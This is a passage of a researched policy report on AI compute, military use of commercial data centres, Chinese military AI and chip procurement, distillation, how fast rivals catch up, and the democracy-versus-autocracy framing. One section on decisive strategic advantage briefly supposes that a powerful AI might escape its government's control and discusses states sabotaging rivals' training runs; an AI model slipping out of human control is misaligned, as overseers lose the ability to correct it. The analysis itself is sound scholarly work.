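A government that relies on a foreign cloud can lose access through sanctions, an export ban or a change in company policy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the government cannot stockpile AI as it might stockpile oil, because each answer requires new computation.

The necessary capacity may be smaller than the political debate suggests. The 1,700 chips in the example above would draw about 2 MW, and a government could run the model on a military base if it had a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produces. Getting the weights is simple for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. The developers of the strongest American models do not release theirs, so an ally that wants to run one in a crisis needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's. A country that wants to train its own frontier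 model needs a far larger site.

A data centre can be vulnerable even on home soil. If a foreign company operates it, the models inside will fall behind without the company's updates, and in a long embargo the chips will wear out without replacements. A data centre is also a large, fixed target, and an Iranian drone hit one of Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

### How a commercial data centre becomes a military asset

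Most of the world's AI chips serve paying customers over the public internet, so an officer cannot use them to analyse secret satellite images. Before a cloud company can handle classified work, it has to separate the machines from its public network, encrypt the connections, employ people with security clearances and satisfy government inspectors. The result is a cleared cloud region, a group of data centres reserved for government work. The military must then load its data, connect its systems and train people to use them.

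Contracts give armed forces access to this capacity. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, covering work at every level of classification. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the four 2025 agreements are worth at most about 0.1 percent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026, an amount the military could not afford.

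The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, depends openly on this private investment. In the AI strategy he signed on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to expand the department's access to compute by drawing on the "hundreds of billions" that companies are investing. He also promised technical standards for new secure data centres. Most of his orders, however, concern obstacles other than compute:

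- Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.
- AI suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", the issue at the heart of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

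Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their users intend. His deadlines may be hard to meet. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, notes that programme managers must also follow binding rules that Congress set in the defence authorisation act for 2026. GenAI.mil, a website for defence staff that is part of the strategy, already offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok for sensitive work, according to the Department of War.

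Leasing military land to data centre developers is another route to military use of their computing capacity. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited developers to build AI data centres on about 3,000 acres across five of its bases. The developers would lease the land and own the buildings. A base's fence and guarded gate help with security, but a data centre there would still need cleared networks and a contract before it did any military work.

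In an emergency, governments can also compel companies to help. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950 that Congress renews periodically, lets the president require firms to put defence orders ahead of other orders. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources. Even with these powers, governments would need time to get security clearances for a data centre's staff and rewire its network. In the first weeks of a war, commercial capacity obtained this way would therefore be most useful for unclassified work such as logistics, which would free machines already approved for classified work to do other tasks.

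### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages: mechanisation (adding machinery), informatisation (adding networks and data) and "intelligentization" (adding AI). Their doctrine treats information as decisive. It calls for paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that let its forces work together, using AI to help find the weak points.

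*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many asked for tools to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others wanted software to help officers make decisions, partly because the PLA sees its officer corps as weak. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The documents cover only what the PLA requested publicly, and classified programmes could look quite different.

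The Chinese military's AI suppliers are mostly civilian. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found that close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won its AI-related contracts were newcomers to defence with no reported state ownership. "Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of using civilian technology for defence. The US government now does much the same through its contracts with AI companies.

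DeepSeek, a private company whose models anyone can download, appears often in the procurement notices. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on its models from a six-month period, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes requests to use DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis, command of groups of unmanned vehicles, and a cyber training range with an "intelligent attack" function.

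Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some praise it because it runs on Huawei's weaker chips. Others complain that the large R1 model does not fit on small drones, while the V3 version reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Data may be a tighter constraint than chips or models. SANA, the Syrian state news agency, summarises a November 2026 report to the US Congress in which Chinese researchers say a lack of realistic, varied data hinders machine perception in unmanned vehicles. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while American forces have two decades of combat records, which Hegseth's strategy lists among American advantages. The same report describes Chinese exercises in 2026 that used AI to recognise targets and distribute fire, so the military has gone beyond issuing procurement notices for at least some of the technology.

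### How many Nvidia chips does the Chinese military have?

Several groups have searched Chinese procurement records for American chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello 2026), written for the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, traces a network of 374 companies in more than 3,800 records. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The records do not show whether restricted chips arrived.

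*AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Washington research group C4ADS, reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Some buyers had military ties that their academic status helped to hide. *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, identifies seven military-linked universities that sought access to the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The report found no sign that any of them wanted large numbers.

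Northwestern Polytechnical is one of the seven. Its management school bought two H200s for about $130,000 in October 2026, according to AsiaOne. Its cybersecurity school had already rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months to adapt AI models and train them further.

The table shows what different numbers of chips could do if each performed as well as an H100, which overstates the A100's performance. It assumes that a chip averages a tenth of its peak speed when answering questions and a fifth when training.

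| Chips | Example | Replies a day | Time to train a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The management school's purchase | 350,000 | 4,000 years |
| 16 | Its cybersecurity school's rented servers | 2.8 million | 500 years |
| 56 | Purchases that C4ADS counted | 10 million | 140 years |
| 100,000 | Nvidia's minimum for an advanced system | 17 billion | one month |
| 1,475,000 | Colossus 2 | 250 billion | two days |

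An Nvidia spokesperson said that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. The company also calls it "silly" to think that the PLA relies on a few dozen second-hand chips when China has millions of its own. This argument is right about training frontier models, but much less convincing about running or adapting a finished model. An eight-chip H200 server has enough memory to hold DeepSeek's full R1 model and could answer more than a million questions a day. Analysts cited in Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* warn that even this much computing capacity helps a laboratory adapt open models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

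The published counts are also minimums. They exclude classified purchases, and C4ADS found that buyers often hide restricted chips inside large mixed orders. The PLA does not depend on Nvidia alone. Reuters found that PLA affiliates also sought and used Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Chinese chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD, according to a congressional commission report covered in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). That gap may not matter much to an army that needs only a few thousand chips. A shortage that holds back companies training frontier models need not hold back the PLA, because the state can have suppliers fill its orders first.

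American chips probably help the PLA more through civilian companies than through its own purchases. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained many of their models on American-designed chips. Once a company has published such a model, a PLA unit can download it and run it on a Huawei server, benefiting from the thousands of Nvidia chips used to train it without buying any.

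### Does invention or adoption decide military advantage?

A country should put its effort into staying at the frontier of AI if having the best model decides wars, but one whose models are several months behind could still come out ahead if organisation matters more. The main theory on the organisational side is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is the price of the equipment, which falls if civilian industry already makes it. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how it works. Forces that experiment a lot and define their purpose broadly have more of it than old forces with settled habits.

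Aircraft carriers are the classic example of a military technology whose inventor lost its lead. Britain's Royal Navy built the first ones, but the American and Japanese navies learned to fight with them at the centre of the fleet, and by the 1940s both had overtaken the British. In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine, a general tool with many military uses. He expected AI from the commercial sector to spread quickly, giving its inventor only a short advantage, while AI that only armed forces use would be harder to copy.

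In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to copy even with stolen designs, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and firms. Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years before the First World War, whereas China spent decades trying to match American fighter aircraft. On this view, organisational skill matters less if a country cannot build the equipment.

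AI partly fits both accounts. A downloadable model is easier to copy than almost any earlier military technology, which supports Horowitz's account, but the chips used to train it are among the hardest to copy, which supports Gilli and Gilli's.

Anthropic argues more strongly for invention, calling model intelligence the most important part of the contest and claiming that a government could field a new targeting or cyber capability in "weeks, not years". It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Anthony King takes nearly the opposite view in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). In a passage quoted in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), he complains that much of the literature has "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored organisation.

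How quickly computing capacity becomes military capability probably depends on how many people have to change the way they work. A small cyber unit can use a new model within days, and Mozilla needed only about a month to get a large benefit from Mythos. Maven began in 2017 and took almost nine years to reach the scale at which it was used in the Iran war, although image-recognition software was available from the start. The Pentagon spent much of that time connecting databases, approving networks and persuading commands to use the system.

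The Iran war cannot settle the dispute, because the United States had better technology, more experience with it and far stronger conventional forces all at once. The theories differ most over a war between two countries that both use advanced AI, and no major powers have yet fought one.

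## Does more computing power keep a country ahead?

Most national AI strategies are based on the assumptions that a country with more compute will build better models, and that better models will bring a lasting economic and military advantage. The first assumption is well supported, although a large advantage in compute has so far given the United States a lead of only months in model capability. The second is harder to test because it depends on what a country can do with a better model before its rivals have one too.

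### Why compute matters

Models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data and computation, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Each improvement takes several times as much computation as the last, so a developer with few chips soon struggles to keep up.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and they can only find out by trying it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that many of the field's most important ideas, including scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Running models for customers, known as inference, takes chips too, and the revenue helps buy more. A chip shortage may hurt inference the most. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025)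 argues that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry.

Developers also use AI to build AI, and the effect is now large enough to measure. In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of research at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration.

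Anthropic argues from these points that a compute advantage compounds. A developer with more chips runs more experiments and finds better methods, which make each of its chips more productive. Its better models then do more of the research, so it finds the next methods sooner. Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead in model capability by 2028 if it stopped Chinese companies from getting American chips and copying American models. The company would profit from such measures, since the Chinese developers are its competitors. The early steps of the argument are still sound, but the last is weak because a lead compounds only if rivals don't get the leader's discoveries.

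### How fast does a given capability get cheaper?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, which makes it useless for long comparisons, so the researchers placed all the models and tests on a single scale:

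score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers then related capability to F, the computation used in training:

C = k log F + b

The number k measures how much capability extra computation adds, and b measures how good the methods are. Models of one generation share the same methods, so comparing large and small models within a generation gives an estimate of k. Across three generations of Meta's Llama, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

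That figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different values of k, so the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The central estimate implies that better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 units. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress comes from algorithms.

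Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if chips now matter mainly for the experiments that lead to better methods.

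### How long does it take a rival to catch up?

Suppose a rival has one-eleventh of the leader's compute and knows the same methods. (Eleven is the ratio that one study, cited by Anthropic, expects between the United States and China if Washington tightens its restrictions.) If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the rival's chips can do six times as much after one year, and eleven times as much after

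ln 11 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

At that point the rival can build a model as good as the leader's is today. If the rival's stock of compute also triples every year, its effective compute grows 6 × 3 = 18-fold a year, and it needs ln 11 / ln 18 ≈ 0.83 years, or about 10 months. The table gives the results for other rates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Rival's compute stays flat | Rival's compute triples yearly |
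|---|---|---|
| None | never | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 2.2 years | 13 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 50 times | 7 months | 6 months |

If the leader and its rival keep improving at the same rate, the rival stays the same number of months behind. A constant ratio of compute therefore gives the leader a constant lead in time. Widening the ratio is an expensive way to lengthen that lead, since doubling it from 11 to 22 adds only three to five months. A lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, would take 36 times the rival's compute if the rival's stock stayed flat and 324 times if it tripled every year. For Anthropic's forecast to hold, the leader would need either a much wider compute gap or methods that rivals cannot copy.

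The calculation leaves out several things, most of which favour the leader:

- Rivals do not learn new methods at once. Even a company that knew them on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, by Epoch AI's reckoning.
- Some methods help large developers more. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, over its predecessor grows as models get bigger.
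- Matching a model is different from running it widely. With one-eleventh of the chips, a rival could serve about one-eleventh as many users, or put one-eleventh as many AI agents to work on research.

National totals can also mislead, because no single developer has all of a country's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites the division of compute among many companies and purposes as a reason why five times the compute might yield a lead of only 3 to 6 months. A government that pooled its country's chips could in principle quickly change the ratio of compute between leading projects, but it would be taking those chips from everyone else who was using them.

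### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI as the age of the American models that the best Chinese ones can match. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests using Ho and colleagues' method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) applied its own combined measure to DeepSeek's V4 model, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability. It compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download; the best open-weight models are Chinese. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives a figure for Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and 80,000 Hours' *China's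 AI runs on American chips* gives one of the most recent overall figures.

| Source | Date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Many tests | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Digital Watch | April 2026 | CAISI's combined measure, DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tests, open models | 4 to 7 months |
| CFR | July 2026 | Hacking tests, Kimi K3 | about 6 months |
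| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Stanford University's AI Index, the outlier, reported in April that the gap had "effectively closed", citing a lead of only 2.7 percent for the best American model, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But a small difference in scores can mean a lag of several months. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a difference of 5 percent. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so that difference was about six months of progress.

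Single releases also make the gap look smaller than it is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an independent index. Within two months, newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026), and government testers had found it well below the frontier at hacking.

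The published figures probably understate the American lead, because they date each model from its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that this hides about two months of the lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) expects it could reach nine months.

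### Why is the gap in models smaller than the gap in compute?

According to ChinaTalk's summary, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, the institute calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about half as long.

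The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants, sends many of them to the stronger model, and uses the replies as training data. The technique has ordinary uses. CNAS (2026) notes that developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and that OpenAI sells tools for doing so. The dispute is about companies that copy a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

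Copying saves compute because the original developer has already done the hardest part. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distilled model instead learns from solutions another model has already produced. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

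In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected 180 million messages in five months. The Chinese government denies the accusations. Anthropic, the source of these numbers, has an interest in the matter, but Chinese models do measurably resemble American ones, and their output sometimes identifies them as Claude or ChatGPT.

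If distillation halves the lead that a 16-fold compute advantage would give, it helps China as much as quadrupling its compute would. That agrees with Epoch AI's rough guess that distillation makes compute several times more productive. Both estimates rest on little evidence, much of it from experiments with DeepSeek's R1. A copy with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. A developer therefore still needs enough compute to train and run a fairly large model.

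Other explanations probably account for less. Rented compute helps Chinese developers, but the 16-fold ratio already includes it. Published methods also help. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But American companies read Chinese papers too. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many work in America. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 such researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

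A developer that only copies can get close to the frontier but cannot pass it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. American companies are also making copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early results show that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the new defences. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming skills, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can test whether the code works. If the defences hold, the gap should widen towards a year as new Chinese models come out, which would be good evidence that distillation mattered as much as the institute thinks.

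### What is a lead of several months worth?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs to keep up with China but finds the claim vague. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, cars and hospitals. Bauschard asks what the leader could do to the other side, and whether that ability would work outside a test, overcome countermeasures and last beyond the next release. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

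Comparing the length of a country's lead with the time needed to use it can make the question more precise. Six months with a better model could matter a great deal to a cyber unit but hardly at all to a project as slow as Maven.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, raises a country's power mainly through its adoption across the whole economy, which takes decades. The deciding factor, in his account, is the supply of ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to each industry. Many other accounts of economic power instead credit the country that invents the most important new products and dominates the industries that make them.

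Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding argues that it did so because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan's strength in electronics to make it the leading economy. That did not happen, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers in the United States.

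Chinese policy seems to follow this theory. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and government. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the approach "fast follow": China accepts that its models will lag for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry, and counts on using them better. Ding himself doubts that China will win this way, because in earlier research he found the country weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

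The theory is based on a few historical cases, in which many other things also changed. AI may spread faster than electricity did, especially if it can help adapt itself to each business. But a lead in models would matter more than adoption only if it gave the leader something that followers could not get cheaply six months later.

### Could AI give one country a decisive advantage?

Some researchers think more computing power could keep a country ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead so large that its owner could dominate the world. The usual argument starts from AI that can do AI research. If it made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might use that lead to find enemy submarines, disable command networks or design weapons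 that nobody else understands before a rival caught up.

In the catch-up calculation, however, faster gains in efficiency shorten the lead, because the rival gets the new methods too. A decisive advantage therefore requires secrecy as well as speed. The leader would have to keep its best models and methods to itself, which would also stop distillation. But a developer that sold no access to its best models would give up much of the revenue that pays for its chips. The advantage would also end if the rival stole the model.

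The leader would also have to turn ideas into equipment. Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones still require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units. A nuclear-armed rival could threaten retaliation as long as even a few of its weapons were likely to survive an attack. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overcome all these obstacles. There is now strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that this could lead to better weapons quickly enough to overcome a nuclear power.

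### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Even the prospect of a decisive advantage could provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no major power would stand by while a rival pursued one. The threatened power would start by spying, then might tamper with the training run or hack the site's power and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear which projects would provoke a response and build large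 data centres far from cities.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubts the analogy with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government may not know how close a rival's AI project is to a dangerous threshold, and governments may disagree about where that threshold lies. Sabotage may also bring only a temporary delay, because a developer that keeps copies of its model and code in several places can resume work elsewhere. The attacker might then have to strike repeatedly, risking a wider war each time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but nuclear rivals could at least be sure what each other's weapons would do.

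The theory is most convincing about large, visible projects. A gigawatt data centre shows up in satellite images and depends on a few substations. The theory is less convincing about improvements in algorithms, which could give a country a sudden lead without it building anything new that a rival could watch or attack.

China might also target Taiwan. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against the island before their advantage became durable. Trying to make the American lead as large as possible would then give China more reason to act early, at the point in the supply chain where the United States is most exposed.

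## Who describes AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies, and what do they mean?

Most of the people who describe AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies are American politicians, heads of AI companies and think tank staff. They agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they use the same words to make at least four different claims: that democracies should set the rules for AI, that the United States should dominate the technology, that China must not gain military superiority, and that other countries should buy American products. A policy that serves one of these aims can defeat another.

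### How a race became a contest of values

People described AI as a race before they described it as a contest between political systems. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The early warnings were mostly about markets and weapons. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

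The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, put more emphasis on political values. In its final report of March 2021, the commission called the competition over AI "also a values competition" and described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a chilling precedent, according to the summary *Final Report presents the NSCAI’s strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021). The commissioners also feared that the United States could lose its military technical superiority to China within a decade, VentureBeat reports. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* argued that the country could not counter authoritarian rivals alone. The commissioners wrote that "the AI future can be democratic", but that technology had already fuelled extremism at home, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021).

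Later that month, President Biden told reporters that the world faced "a battle between the utility of democracies in the 21st century and autocracies". He was talking about government in general, and whether elected leaders could still get things done. His officials soon applied the idea to technology. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips, and the first broad chip controls on China followed three weeks later. But Biden's National Security Strategy, published the same month as the controls, also promised to work with undemocratic countries that supported a rules-based international system. His officials seem to have cared more about China than about autocracy in general. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with Biden's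 senior team "came back to China".

### Four claims in the same words

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made all four claims together in the Washington Post in July 2024. He asked whether the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power, and wrote that there was "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) lists his four proposals: better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. The first three would mainly strengthen American companies and an American-led coalition, while the last would give other countries a say in the rules.

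Anthropic makes the fullest argument about rules in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026. It claims that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for its use everywhere, so democracies need to be at the frontier. Anthropic sometimes uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over model intelligence, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. The argument is weakest in linking where AI is built to who sets the rules. The European Union has few frontier developers, but its AI Act binds American companies that sell there, so a large market can also give a government power over the rules. Although Anthropic refers to authoritarian regimes in general, it says it concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because no other such regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench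 itself.

The military claim is the core of the "entente strategy", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and block its rivals' access to chips. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick, and offer AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Three years is about five times the measured American lead over China, which is about seven months.

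At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance combined a warning about authoritarian regimes with a sales pitch for American AI. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the "partner of choice" for foreign buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. He also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for spying and propaganda, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. A government that believes the warning has a reason to avoid Chinese equipment, and the main alternative is American.

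Three months later OpenAI turned the idea into a product, a programme called "OpenAI for Countries". It offered to help governments build data centres and give their citizens a local version of ChatGPT, while partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI called this "democratic AI", by which it meant that people can choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete freely. The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. "Democratic" here described the supplier and the principles it claimed for its product, not how the buyer's government would behave towards its citizens.

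Amodei objects to this commercial version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he criticises the instinct to treat AI as trade policy aimed at spreading "our technology stack". He compares AI's importance to that of nuclear weapons. A month earlier, however, Anthropic had urged the US government to champion exports of American AI. The two positions are compatible if the exports go to countries that accept the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. They conflict when a government wants American chips but refuses those standards.

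Two hypothetical cases show how far the four aims diverge.

| Aim | An American company builds a data centre in the UAE | A European developer overtakes the American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies set the rules | Helps only if the UAE accepts those rules | No loss |
| The United States dominates | Helps if Washington keeps control of the chips | A defeat |
| China gains no military superiority | Harmless if China cannot use the chips | No loss while Europe is an ally |
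| Other countries buy American | A success | A defeat |

### American dominance or democratic leadership?

Donald Trump's administration mostly speaks of dominance. The officials who introduced its AI Action Plan in July 2025 wrote that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. They offered American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan does call for countering "authoritarian influence" in international bodies, but it promotes American values there, and its offer to foreign buyers sets no conditions on how they govern. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026.

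Someone can hold both views by assuming that American dominance will produce democratic rules. This is plausible because the United States is a democracy and its companies answer to its courts and voters. But the two goals lead to different policies. A government seeking dominance can treat a Gulf monarchy as a good partner and European regulation as an obstacle, whereas one seeking democratic rule-making should be wary of the monarchy and regard the regulation as a legitimate contribution. At the Paris summit, Vance criticised European technology rules. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, while France, India and China signed it, so the split over AI governance on that occasion was not between democracies and autocracies.

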